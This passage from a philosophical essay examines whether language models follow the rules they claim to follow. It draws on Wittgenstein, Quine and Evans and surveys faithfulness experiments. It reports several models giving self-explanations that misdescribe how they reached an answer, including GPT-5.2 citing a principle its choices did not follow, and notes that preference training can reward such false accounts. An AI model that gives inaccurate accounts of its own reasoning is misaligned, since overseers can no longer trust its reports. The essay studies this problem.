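The broad half is weaker. Suppose a factory makes a batch of processors with a flaw, so that the instruction for addition drops the carry in a few rare sums. The bits cause the operation as reliably in these chips as in good ones, yet these chips add wrongly. They are wrong because engineers have specified, in a manual others can read, what the instruction is for. If a chip's own causal links were all that fixed the instruction's meaning, the flawed chip would be correctly executing a slightly different instruction, and no chip could ever make a mistake. The example shows that a code can have a correct use without anyone checking each use, but not that reliable causes alone make the use correct. It is a further question whether anything inside a machine could settle which rule it follows.

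A trained network has even less of a standard of this kind than the flawed chip. Anthropic's engineers designed Haiku's layers and its training procedure, but nobody specified what the feature for 6 and 9 was supposed to do. If that feature became active for 6 and 8, no specification would make that an error. Fodor's example therefore can't show that Haiku's internal code has rules it can break. Haiku's explanation can still be false, because it was in English.

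### Miller's reply and Galli's

Miller thinks that deep neural networks undermine Fodor's defence. To use the narrow half of the dilemma, Fodor needs states that really are internal and mental, and that others can know without introspection. Miller argues that classical machine learning has no such states, because people merely project meaning onto it. He thinks deep networks do have such states, but the networks are black boxes, and nobody can understand their states just by tracking the lower-level changes those states depend on. People can understand them only in a context they share with the network, and a shared context makes error possible. Miller concludes that the language of artificial intelligence isn't private and that Wittgenstein's argument stands.

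His claim about context fits how researchers have since worked. Ameisen and colleagues identified Haiku's addition features using plots that would have meant little to someone who didn't know what addition was. When they mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9, the same knowledge allowed them to correct the mistake.

It isn't clear that this undermines Fodor's defence, though. The narrow half of the dilemma requires only that outsiders can understand the network, even if they need a shared context to do so. The objection threatens only a stronger version of the defence, on which outsiders could read the inner code without any shared practice. Miller also needs the network to be capable of error in using its own code, if the code is to count as a language, but the mislabelled feature shows only that a shared context makes it possible for researchers to be wrong about the network. His premise that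 deep networks have genuine mental states is at least as controversial as anything in Fodor, although a verdict on Haiku's explanation doesn't depend on that premise.

In *Language Models and the Private Language Argument*, a chapter of *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence*, Galli (2024) discusses an attempt to build a private language in a neural network. Lowney, Levy, Meroney and Gayler proposed in 2020 that their model could answer the problems Wittgenstein raised. Galli thinks that networks of this general kind are good at capturing how a word's meaning depends on its context, but he denies that the model captures Wittgenstein's beetle-in-the-box example. In that example (*Philosophical Investigations*, §293), everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's. The boxes might hold different things, or nothing, and people could go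 on using the word as before, so whatever is in the box plays no part in what the word means. Galli concludes that Wittgenstein's argument also holds for deep-learning models, even if one distinguishes strong and weak definitions of private language.

That conclusion is compatible with a model's rules being only hidden. If a private language is impossible, networks can't have one either, so whatever a network has is not a private language. The beetle is a poor comparison for Haiku's sum, because the researchers opened the box. They could do so only because "carry" has a use that doesn't depend on what is in any particular box.

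### Asking the same model again

Most users never inspect the inside of a model, although it is open to inspection. If they doubt its account of a rule, the obvious check is to ask again, which brings them much closer to the diarist's problem of having no independent check.

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind studied a related problem with using sequence models, the broad class that includes language models, to choose actions. They found that such a model can fall into a delusion in which it "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". Esanu's *Scrutinizing the foundations* explains the problem with one of their examples. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, in which the opened box always contains the prize.

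Now the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. Write *a* for the box that it opens. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it calculates

P(prize | *a*) = 1.

But the model's choice carries no information about the boxes. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, something the model did rather than something it observed, which statisticians write as do(*a*):

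P(prize | do(*a*)) = ½.

The numbers differ because the expert's knowledge is a confounder, meaning that it affected both which box was opened and what was in it. Without a hidden confounder, the two calculations agree, and Ortega and colleagues note that the problem may not affect many practical domains much.

A model may treat its own earlier explanation as evidence of how it worked. When a person writes "I carried the 1", the sentence is good evidence that she did, because people usually know how they did a sum. The same sentence from Haiku isn't good evidence, because Haiku learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. But suppose a user asks, "Are you sure you carried?" The earlier explanation is now part of the text from which Haiku computes its reply. If Haiku gives that explanation as much weight as it would give a person's, it will say yes, and its confidence will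 come from its own previous answer. Ortega and colleagues didn't study reports like this one, so experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. Further training might also teach a model to give less weight to what it has already said.

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier explanation but not the training that produced it. The strength of the second answer as evidence is the probability that the model says it carried if it did, divided by the probability that it says so if it didn't. If it would say so in 95 cases out of 100 either way, the ratio is 1, and hearing the explanation again should leave the user as unsure as before. The user is then like Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Unlike those copies, two answers from a model can differ. If one describes carrying and the other says that the model remembered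 the sum, the user learns that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

### Asking another model, or looking elsewhere

A second model is a better check on some mistakes. If the first model's explanation contains a slip such as 3+5+1=8, another model may well catch it, because the slip was probably a one-off. But if both models learned from the same textbooks, both learned that people add by carrying. The second model will likely rate an explanation that describes carrying as plausible without any evidence of what happened in the first, so their agreement is evidence of what people write about addition.

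A model can check another model's explanation if it has evidence that would have been different had the explanation been false. For example, if someone gave the second model the attribution graph for 36+59, its verdict could depend on whether the graph contained anything like a carried 1. The circuit study meets this condition, because neither Haiku's explanation nor another model's approval of it could have changed the results of the interventions.

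A check can be independent of both models and still test the wrong thing. Any calculator will confirm that 36+59 is 95, which shows that the answer conforms to the rule of addition but doesn't show whether Haiku carried the 1.

In all these cases, only the evidence gets better or worse. Haiku's claim to have carried would have been no truer if nobody had traced the circuit and everyone had just kept asking it. The standard for whether a report is true disappears only if people let the model's answers define what they are supposed to report. Suppose a company asks its model ten times which policy led it to refuse a request, and records the most frequent answer as the policy the model applied. If that is all the company means by "applied", the record can't be wrong about the model, except through a counting error, but it is no longer about what led to the refusal. The company could avoid this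 by treating the ten answers as evidence of what led to the refusal, which might differ from the most frequent answer.

Esanu accepts that a language model can't have a private language in the strict sense, and she thinks that models lack the shared practices that make speakers' words correct or incorrect. But she suggests a more gradual danger, that models could come to have a private language in a "weak sense", a way of talking that drifts steadily away from human language. Her example is GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, which listed Wittgenstein as the author of Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* when asked for references. Ortega and colleagues describe how such errors could build up if people added a model's output to its later training data, since retraining would then confirm its mistakes.

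"Private" seems the wrong word for this, even in a weak sense. Anyone can look up who wrote the book in a library catalogue, and Esanu can speak of drift only because there is human language to drift from. Her worry still matters for checking, because if models' explanations of their own reasoning become a large part of what later models learn from, asking a newer model to judge an older one becomes more like asking the older one again.

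### Codes that agents invent for each other

Some AI systems use signs that no person taught them. Researchers can give two agents, programs that learn by trial and error, a task they can only do well by cooperating and a channel with a few meaningless symbols. The agents often develop a code that people find hard to read.

Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, calls such a code an "AI private language" but argues that it satisfies Wittgenstein's requirement. In Zhang's experiment, two agents start from fixed corners of a five-by-five grid and must reach a treasure at the same time. Each can see the treasure and its own position but not its partner's, and each sends one of four symbols at every step. They earn 10 points for arriving together and lose 1 for each step they take. Zhang argues that the partner serves as the other speakers and the reward provides the public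 test, because the agents lose points when they misunderstand each other.

The code isn't private. A simple classifier could guess an agent's situation from its symbols more often than chance, although Zhang describes the code as having no recoverable translation into human language. The experimenter could also have recorded every symbol and every position on the grid, and worked out the code as an explorer might work out a stranger's language. The experiment's figures need some caution, because Zhang reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the symbols, and the maximum for a choice among four symbols is 2 bits.

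It is less clear that the reward supplies a standard of correctness. It depends on where the two agents and the treasure are, which is independent of how things seem to either agent. But it measures how well the pair did, not whether a symbol was right. When the agents take too long, they lose the same points whether the sender chose the wrong symbol, the receiver responded badly to the right one, or one of them took a poor route. Swapping two symbols throughout both agents' sending and responding would also leave the score unchanged, while swapping them in only one agent would probably lower it. So Zhang is right that an agent's symbol can be wrong by a standard outside that agent, but that standard comes from the pair's settled way of using the symbols, and the reward only explains why they settled on a way that works.

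Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, use a task in which it is easier to say what a message should convey. Each agent starts with a random state, 0, 1 or 2, that its partner can't see. To act correctly towards its partner, an agent has to add the partner's state, its own number (called its context) and the number of the time step, then take the remainder after dividing by 3. If the partner's state is 2, the agent's context is 4 and the time step is 1, the total is 7 and the correct action is 1. An agent that took the partner's state to be 1 would get a total of 6 and wrongly choose action 0. Wu and Xiao call the starting states private, but they mean only that the other agent can't see them. The researchers set the states themselves and can train a classifier to read them from an agent's internal activity.

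In one version, each agent also receives an echo of its own last message, but a quarter of the time the system replaces the echo with a random symbol. Wu and Xiao report that the agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the message they had meant to send. This resembles checking one's own work, but it can reveal only a changed echo. If an agent sends the wrong symbol for its state and the echo returns intact, the echo still matches the message it meant to send. The mistake becomes apparent only when the partner relies on the message and chooses the wrong action.

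A language model's training can also include rewards, for instance when people compare its answers and the developer trains it towards those they prefer. By Zhang's reasoning, such rewards would give the model's explanations a public test too. But a person who reads Haiku's account of 36+59 sees a clear and familiar method that leads to the right answer. They would probably prefer it to an accurate description, in which one path estimates that the sum is near 92 and another determines that it ends in 5. The reward would be public and independent of how things seemed to the model, but it would still favour the false explanation.

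## The difference between conforming to a rule and following it

Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer of 95 *conformed* to the rule of addition because the rule requires that answer. A person *follows* a rule only if the rule also has something to do with why she acts that way.

Onlookers can easily mistake conforming to a rule for following it. In *Pragmatist Intelligence*, Bikić and Mukherjee (2024) give the example of someone who is quiet in a cemetery. She might be observing a custom of respect for the dead, or she might have a sore throat and never have heard of the custom. Bikić and Mukherjee think it is still unclear how to determine objectively whether a system follows a rule or the rule merely describes the system's behavior. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers have meant different things by "following", so "I applied the rule" can be true in one sense and false in another.

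### What following adds

Wittgenstein drew the distinction in the Blue Book, a set of notes that he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933–34 and that the Wittgenstein Project now publishes online. He separates a process that is in accordance with a rule from a process that involves one. Suppose a teacher writes down 1, 2, 3, 4 and asks him to square the numbers, and he writes 1, 4, 9, 16 underneath. His answers accord with the rule of squaring, but they accord just as well with any number of other rules. One of these is

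n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4).

The added product is zero for each of the first four numbers, so the two rules agree on all of them. For 5, squaring gives 25 and the longer rule gives 49.

Wittgenstein says it would make no difference if he had also written out 1×1, 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4, because those calculations accord with many rules too. But if he had written down the rule of squaring in algebra to get his results, that rule would be involved in a sense in which no other was. By "involved" he means that the expression of the rule forms part of the process, whether the process takes place on paper or in someone's head.

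The pupil must also use the expression to get her answers. She could write "n²" at the top of the page and then copy her neighbour's. In Wittgenstein's chess example, a beginner learns the game from a table that shows each piece beside the moves it can make. The rules are involved in her play if she finds the piece's shape in the table and makes one of the moves shown beside it. If she later plays without the table, the teaching may have worked only as a drill, which Wittgenstein compares to installing an electrical connection between a switch and a bulb. The teaching is then part of the history of her moves, which he excludes from the question of whether a rule is involved, because a rule, so far as it interests him, "does not act at a distance".

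W. V. Quine (1970) makes a similar distinction in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. He imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammar books. The books' rules allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys from both schools end up sounding alike. What all the boys say *fits* both systems of rules, meaning that both describe it truly, but each system *guides* only the boys who learned from it. What native English speakers say also fits both systems, much as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. Quine says neither system guides them, because a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it.

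This definition requires that the rule cause the behaviour and that the person be able to state the rule. A person can meet the second condition without meeting the first. For example, a boy might be able to recite his grammar book although he learned all his English from films. It is harder to say whether a rule can cause behaviour in someone who can't state it, and Quine doubted that linguists who believed in such rules had explained what they meant.

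The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a case that fits neither of Quine's categories comfortably. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes his 1974 definition of *pattern-governed* behaviour, which shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce that pattern and weakened the tendency to depart from it. The behaviour doesn't come from an intention to produce the pattern. A small child who says "mice" and never "mouses" may be like this, if adults have corrected her often enough. She doesn't conform by chance, because their corrections explain why she says "mice", but she has no rule in mind.

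Auerbach takes Sellars's main point to be that following a rule doesn't require intentionality. Sellars's definition supports a weaker claim, that past training can explain a pattern even when nobody who shows it intends to. The definition doesn't settle what the training produced. If a teacher rewards a pupil only for squaring 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rewards strengthen any habit that gives those four answers, including one that will give 49 for 5. The definition suits language models well, since developers train them by strengthening some tendencies and weakening others, but for the same reason we can't use it to determine which of several rules a model has come to follow.

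### The regress of consulting rules

Following a rule can't always require consulting a statement of it, because consulting a statement is itself something a person can do correctly or incorrectly.

Lewis Carroll published the best-known version of the problem in 1895, as a conversation between Achilles and a Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts two statements about a triangle:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

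B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But the Tortoise doesn't yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and the list keeps growing. The Tortoise agrees to every statement of the rule of inference but never makes the inference. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* summarizes Carroll's moral as the claim that a rule is not reducible to a set of statements.

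That essay, written when OpenAI's o1-mini was among the leading models, compares the Tortoise with a language model that writes out its reasoning, makes a mistake and doesn't benefit from correction. The comparison works for a model that repeats the right principle and then gives the wrong answer, but it fits less well when the model gets the answer right, because the Tortoise never draws the conclusion. The essay also points out that written reasoning is more output from the model. A teacher who sees a child's working normally takes it to show how the child got the answer, and will accept that the child knows how to multiply despite a slip. With a model, someone has to establish separately that the written steps led to the answer.

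In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars finds a regress in the view that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. To obey a rule, in this sense, a learner has to understand a statement of it in some language. She would need to have learned that language already by obeying its rules, which would be stated in yet another language, and so nobody could ever start. Sellars introduced the idea of pattern-governed behaviour to avoid this result, because a child can acquire a pattern through training before she understands any statement of a rule.

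Wittgenstein answers in the Blue Book that the chain of reasons for an action has a beginning. He thinks people miss this because they confuse a route someone could have taken with the one he took. Wherever a traveller is, he *could* have come from a place ten yards away, and he could have reached that place from another ten yards further back, but it doesn't follow that he has been travelling for ever. Similarly, a person asked why she took a step in a calculation can often find a reason, and then a reason for that reason, but she need not have gone through them all to take the step.

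In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that his reasons for following a rule as he does eventually run out. He calls this point bedrock, and there he simply acts (§217). When he writes, "I obey the rule blindly" (§219), he means that he doesn't choose. Someone who adds 6 and 9 doesn't usually consider 14, 15 and 16 and then look for a reason to prefer 15. She can still check her work and find a mistake, so acting blindly in this sense is compatible with being careful.

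The regress shows that a person must sometimes follow a rule without consulting a statement of it. A falling stone doesn't consult a statement or make a choice either, but it isn't following a rule. Wittgenstein looked for the difference between the stone and the person in training and custom, and his remarks about reasons don't explain it. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed an account based on how a person's abilities depend on one another.

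### One hundred sentences

Evans and Davies were dealing with a question that Quine had raised against Noam Chomsky and his followers. Those linguists held that speakers are guided by unstated rules of grammar, and that when two grammars allow the same sentences, one may be right about the speakers and the other wrong. Quine asked what would make one right and the other wrong. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. A linguist could ask the speakers which division is correct, but Quine objected that the linguist doesn't understand that question any better than they do. He thought talk of unstated guidance made sense only if it was connected with dispositions to behave in observable ways, beyond accepting some strings of words as sentences and rejecting others. He was prepared to be convinced, but wanted clearer criteria.

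Evans's 1981 reply uses a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so the language has 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry. The predicate "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) compares three theories that give the meanings of all 100 sentences.

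The first theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, and another is that "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy.

The second theory has 21 axioms: ten for what each name stands for, ten for what each predicate applies to, and one for combining them, on which a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for. Working out the meaning of "Fa" takes three axioms: the one on which "a" stands for John, the one on which "F" applies to bald things, and the one that combines them.

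The two theories give the same results for every sentence, so a speaker who understands all 100 sentences conforms to both. Evans suggested that to say she tacitly knows a theory is to credit her with one disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. If she tacitly knows the 21-axiom theory, the same disposition for "a" is involved whenever she understands one of the ten sentences that contain it. If she tacitly knows the 100-axiom theory, she has a separate disposition for each sentence. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that a satisfactory theory then has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up these dispositions.

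This causal structure affects what a speaker learns and forgets together. Suppose the community adds a new name, "k", and both kinds of speaker learn that "Fk" means that Kate is bald. The speaker with shared dispositions can then understand "Gk" and the other new sentences about Kate, while the speaker with separate dispositions has to learn each one. If an injury destroys the shared disposition for "a", the speaker stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it. A speaker with separate dispositions could forget "Fa" and still understand "Ga".

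The third theory has 20 axioms. It drops the combining axiom, and each of its ten predicate axioms instead states when a sentence with that predicate is true. For example, a sentence with "F" is true if and only if the thing its name stands for is bald. The patterns of learning and loss described so far don't distinguish this theory from the one with 21 axioms, but Davies argued in 1987 that patterns of revision can. Suppose the community starts to use all these sentences as denials, so that "Fa" now means that John is not bald. A speaker with a separate disposition for combining names and predicates can change all 100 meanings by adjusting that one disposition. A speaker whose dispositions match the 20-axiom theory has to revise ten of them, and might revise the one for "F" before the one for "G".

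Davies also used revision to deal with an awkward case. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of the 100 sentences in 100 separate memory cells, arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells working, and a supply failure can wipe out a whole row or column. If the row for "a" failed, the speaker would lose every sentence containing "a", as if a shared disposition had gone. But the cells in that row share only a nutrient supply, which would flow in the same way whatever meanings they stored. If the speaker learned that "Fa" was now about James and not John, the shared supply would not lead her to revise "Ga" as well.

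The 2020 essay doubts that revision solves the problem, since someone could invent an equivalent of the nutrient story for it. For instance, a mechanism might rewrite the rest of the row whenever the speaker changed one cell. This mechanism would have to use what the change was about, so it would be closer to a real axiom for "a" than a nutrient is. But the speaker would still consult only one cell when she heard "Ga", so the axiom would explain how she updates her memory, not how she understands the sentence. Patterns of learning, loss and revision are therefore evidence for tacit knowledge, but they can mislead. On this account, a claim of tacit knowledge requires that a shared state is at work each time she understands one of the sentences.

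Heal (1994) called Davies's version the best account of tacit knowledge then available. Others deny that tacit knowledge is knowledge at all, and Evans agreed that it isn't ordinary knowledge. He compared a person's belief that a food is poisonous with the state of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill. The person can use her belief for many purposes, such as avoiding the food, keeping it from her family, or taking small doses to build up resistance, while the rat's state only keeps it away from the food. Tacit knowledge of an axiom is like the rat's state, since the speaker uses it only to speak and understand the language. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state gives the speaker no reasons or justifications and should not be called knowledge.

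That may be right, but a guidance claim is about what produced an output, and a state can help produce an output even if it has no other use. Wright's objection, which the essay also reports, is more serious. He suggested that the shared states might respond only to the form of words, not their meaning. A state that responds to the letter "a" could explain why a speaker understands either all ten sentences or none of them, without having anything to do with John. If a rule is about amounts of money, it matters whether a system responds to the amount or to how it is written.

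Researchers can look inside a neural network for the kind of shared state that Evans's account requires. Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 roughly qualifies, because it was active in both a sum and a journal citation. But it covers only one pair of digits, so by itself it isn't a general rule for adding digits. Davies thought that descriptions in terms of tacit knowledge are only approximately true of neural networks, whose workings don't divide cleanly into one part for each axiom. A claim that a rule guides a network may therefore be roughly true.

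### Four ways to approve a refund

An invented example shows how one of the three claims in a model's report can be true while another is false. A company requires approval for refunds over $100. Four AI systems handle its refund requests, which range from $0.01 to $999.99, and either pay each one or send it to a manager.

- The *reader* looks at the policy text each time, takes the limit from it and checks whether the amount is greater.
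- The *trained system* has no policy text. Training on past decisions has left it with a single internal comparison between the amount and 100, which it uses for every request.
- The *digit system* sends a request to the manager if the amount has three digits before the decimal point.
- The *copier* sends on any request that a human reviewer has marked.

A customer asks for a $240 refund, and the reviewer marks the request. All four systems send it to the manager and add, "I applied the rule that refunds over $100 need approval." The claims in that sentence can be assessed as follows.

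| System | Conformity: the rule requires this output | Guidance: the rule or its steps produced it | Identity: it was this rule and not a lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | True | True | True |
| Trained system | True | True on Evans's account | True |
| Digit system | True | False | False |
| Copier | True | False | False |

The conformity claim is true of all four because it depends only on the output and the policy. It could be false for another request. The digit system agrees with the policy on all but one of the 99,999 possible amounts. The exception is a refund of exactly $100.00, which has three digits before the decimal point but isn't over $100. The digit system would send it to the manager, although the policy doesn't require this. The copier conforms whenever the reviewer does.

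The reader's guidance claim is true by every standard discussed so far, because the text of the rule is part of the process and affects the result. If the company changed the limit in the text to $300, the reader would pay the $240 at once. But the text doesn't include instructions for comparing two amounts, and, as the regress shows, adding them would only postpone the point at which the reader has to act without instructions. If the reader had applied the words "over $100" by counting digits, it would have consulted the policy and still followed a different rule. Its identity claim is true because the reader does compare the amounts.

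Whether the trained system's guidance claim is true depends on the sense of "following". In the Blue Book's sense the rule is not involved, because no expression of it plays a part in the decision. The system also fails Quine's test, since it can state the rule but the statement doesn't guide what it does. On Evans's account the claim is true, because the same comparison produces the decision for every amount. Evans's standard seems better for this report, because "I applied the rule that refunds over $100 need approval" doesn't mention a text, though "I looked up the policy" would be false. If training had instead left the system with 99,999 separate responses, one for each amount, the guidance claim would be false on Evans's account too, even though every decision would be the same.

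The digit system could have had the same training as the trained system. If no past request was for exactly $100.00, every past decision fitted both the policy and the digit cue, and the training rewarded them equally. Both systems' behaviour is then pattern-governed in Sellars's sense. They would still treat a request for $100.00 differently, which makes the digit system's identity claim false even if no customer ever makes such a request. They also differ in how an engineer could revise them. If the company lowered its limit to $80, an engineer could correct the trained system's decisions for every amount by changing one number. The digit system has no such number, and making it respond to two digits instead of three would set the limit at $10.

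The digit system responds to the numeral and not to the amount, so it isn't following the neighbouring rule that refunds of $100 or more need approval. The digit cue agrees with that rule on every amount in the range when people write the amounts in the usual way. But if someone entered $85 as "$085.00", the system would send it to the manager. This was Wright's worry about states that are sensitive only to form.

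The copier's guidance claim is false for a different reason. If the reviewer read the policy and applied it carefully, the $240 request went to the manager because of the rule, in the sense that the rule explains the reviewer's mark. It would then be true that the company handled the request under its policy. But the copier's claim is that it applied the rule, and its own part in the decision doesn't depend on the amount. If the reviewer marked a $40 refund by mistake, the copier would send that to the manager too, and could attach the same explanation.

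## What experiments on stated rules count as a true report

We know which of the four refund systems applied the company's rule because the systems are invented. Researchers don't start with that knowledge about a real language model, so to judge whether its stated rule is right, they have to compare it with something. Whatever they choose becomes the correctness condition of their experiment. Some compare the stated rule with the rule they used to set the task, some with the model's other answers, and some with the causes of its answers. Many call an explanation "faithful" if it passes their test, so two studies of faithfulness can measure different things.

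### The rule behind the task

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested models on rules they had chosen themselves. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, contains strings of five words labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". In one test, a model sees labelled examples and has to label a new string. In a separate test, it sees the same kind of examples and has to state the rule.

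Labelling ordinary strings correctly doesn't show which rule a model uses. If it has only seen "dog" in lower case, nobody can tell whether it would count "DOG" as a match. Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered the strings in 15 ways, such as misspelling the key word or moving it. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these tests and still use the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never comes up. The tests can't settle whether the model uses the intended rule, so they settled for a model whose behaviour came as close to that rule as they could manage.

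GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed extra training to get that close. It then correctly labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings for ten rules, but failed every time the researchers asked it to state those rules in its own words. They then trained it on 500 correct explanations, excluding the rule they were testing each time. It still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly, and it succeeded more than 15% of the time for only one. Without extra training, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in 72% of cases on the three rules it applied best, compared with 7% for GPT-3 on its own best three.

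The researchers had done most of this work by June 2023, so the figures are dated. The "correct" explanations may also not have been true of GPT-3, a difficulty with the design that newer models don't remove. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of GPT-3's training and then tested it on that kind, it often departed from the intended rule. With strings that contained Markdown, a simple code for formatting text, it reached 90% for only three of the ten rules. If GPT-3 was using a messier rule similar to the intended one, the explanations taught it to describe a rule it didn't quite follow.

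Sherburn and colleagues allow for this to some extent. They accept an unexpected answer as correct if it describes the model's behaviour over a wide range of strings, so in principle they judge answers against behaviour and use the intended rule as a proxy for it. They also warn that a correct answer isn't enough to show that a model has described its own process. The model can see the labelled examples when it states the rule, so it could work out the rule from them, as could a person who had never labelled a string.

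### The model's own answers

Later work shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave GPT-4 a task that psychologists had used with people. The model sees sets of up to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape, with correct labels showing which ones are "wudsy", a made-up adjective. It then has to state the rule for what counts as wudsy and label a new set. The researchers turned each stated rule into a short computer program to check which labels it implied.

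They asked whether the stated rule implied the labels GPT-4 then gave, and whether it was the true rule for "wudsy". For the 34 rules that depend only on an object's own features, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but its final statement matched the true rule for only 44.1% of them. The other 78 rules involve comparisons with the rest of the set, such as being the only blue object. GPT-4 never stated one of these correctly at the end, although in a sample of them its labels agreed with its stated rule 95.5% of the time. In one case the true rule was that wudsy objects are among the smallest in their set, but GPT-4's final rule was a list of sizes and shapes that fitted only 35% of the labels it had seen.

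That list is a wrong answer to "what does 'wudsy' mean?", but it may be a right answer to "what rule are you using?" GPT-4's stated rules closely agreed with its labels, which is some evidence that its answers to the second question were usually right. An experimenter who scored only whether the stated rule matched the true rule would have counted GPT-4's mistakes about the task as mistakes about the rule it was using.

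Even a match doesn't establish that the stated rule is the one the model used. For the rule "not a circle", GPT-4 answered "triangle or rectangle", which the researchers counted as a match because every object in the experiment had one of three shapes. A hexagon would satisfy the first rule but not the second. Size, colour and shape can be combined in 27 ways, and a list contains about 75 objects. If each combination is equally likely, one or two will typically never appear, and a stated rule that gets those wrong can still fit every label in the list.

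A more serious problem with the agreement between GPT-4's rules and its labels is that GPT-4 stated the rule first and gave the labels later in the same reply, so it computed the labels from text that included the rule. Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the rule and the labels came from a common representation. But GPT-4 may also have used the written rule as the refund reader uses the policy. The rule would then be involved in Wittgenstein's sense, and "I used this rule" would be true partly because GPT-4 had written the rule down. It wouldn't follow that GPT-4 had been using that rule before anyone asked. Having to state a rule also lowered its accuracy on the later objects, from 98.7% to 93.4% for the simpler rules, which suggests that the request changed how it did the task.

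A test can avoid this problem by collecting the other answers separately. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements and explain them. In one task, a model read a patient's details and said whether the patient had heart disease. The researchers then chose a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two details, and asked the model about it separately. Other models predicted that second answer twice, once knowing only the model's first answer and once after also reading its explanation.

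Write *A* for the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *B* for the share with it. The plain gain is B − A. But if predictors are already right 90% of the time, no explanation can add more than 10 percentage points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (B − A) / (1 − A).

Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%. The plain gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30%. A normalised gain of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative one would mean that they lowered accuracy. Across the 18 models, plain gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

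Randomness accounts for part of the shortfall, because a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions is not fully predictable, however good its explanations are. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor could have reached 77.8%, and its explanations reached 35.6%. The averages also don't show how often explanations misled every predictor. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle it cited supports going straight on in both versions, so its first answer did not come from applying that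 principle regardless of who was in the road.

A good score is harder to interpret. An explanation may help the predictor because it describes how the model decides, or because its tone reveals that the case was a close call and a small change could reverse the answer. A true explanation adds nothing to the score if the predictor would have guessed it anyway. The score therefore measures how much a reader learns about the model's behaviour from an explanation, which is valuable to know but different from whether the explanation is true.

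### The causes of an answer

A claim about what caused an answer is also a claim about what would have happened without that cause, so the simplest way to test it is to change the input. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked a model to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative and to name the most important word. If the model called "I hate waking up early" negative and named "hate", the researchers blanked out "hate" and asked again. They counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed.

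By this test, two versions of an open model called Tulu-2 gave faithful explanations 12% and 14% of the time. The researchers then trained each version on better explanations, which they had found by blanking out each word in turn to see which affected its answer most. The scores rose to 30% and 25.5%, close to the most that a model naming a single word could have scored, because blanking out even the most influential word changed the answer in only 34% and 30% of the sentences the researchers checked.

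The test is too strict because it can reject a correct explanation when a sentence contains more than one cause. In "I hate this awful film", both "hate" and "awful" may contribute to a negative answer, and either might be enough alone. If so, removing "hate" doesn't change the answer, even though "hate" contributed to it.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted the causes themselves. They invented 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Every option had five attributes, for example ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers picked a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. An option's score was

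w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each *x* is the value of an attribute on a common scale and each *w* is its weight. The character chose whichever of two options scored higher. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, to make new choices and to report how heavily they weighed each attribute.

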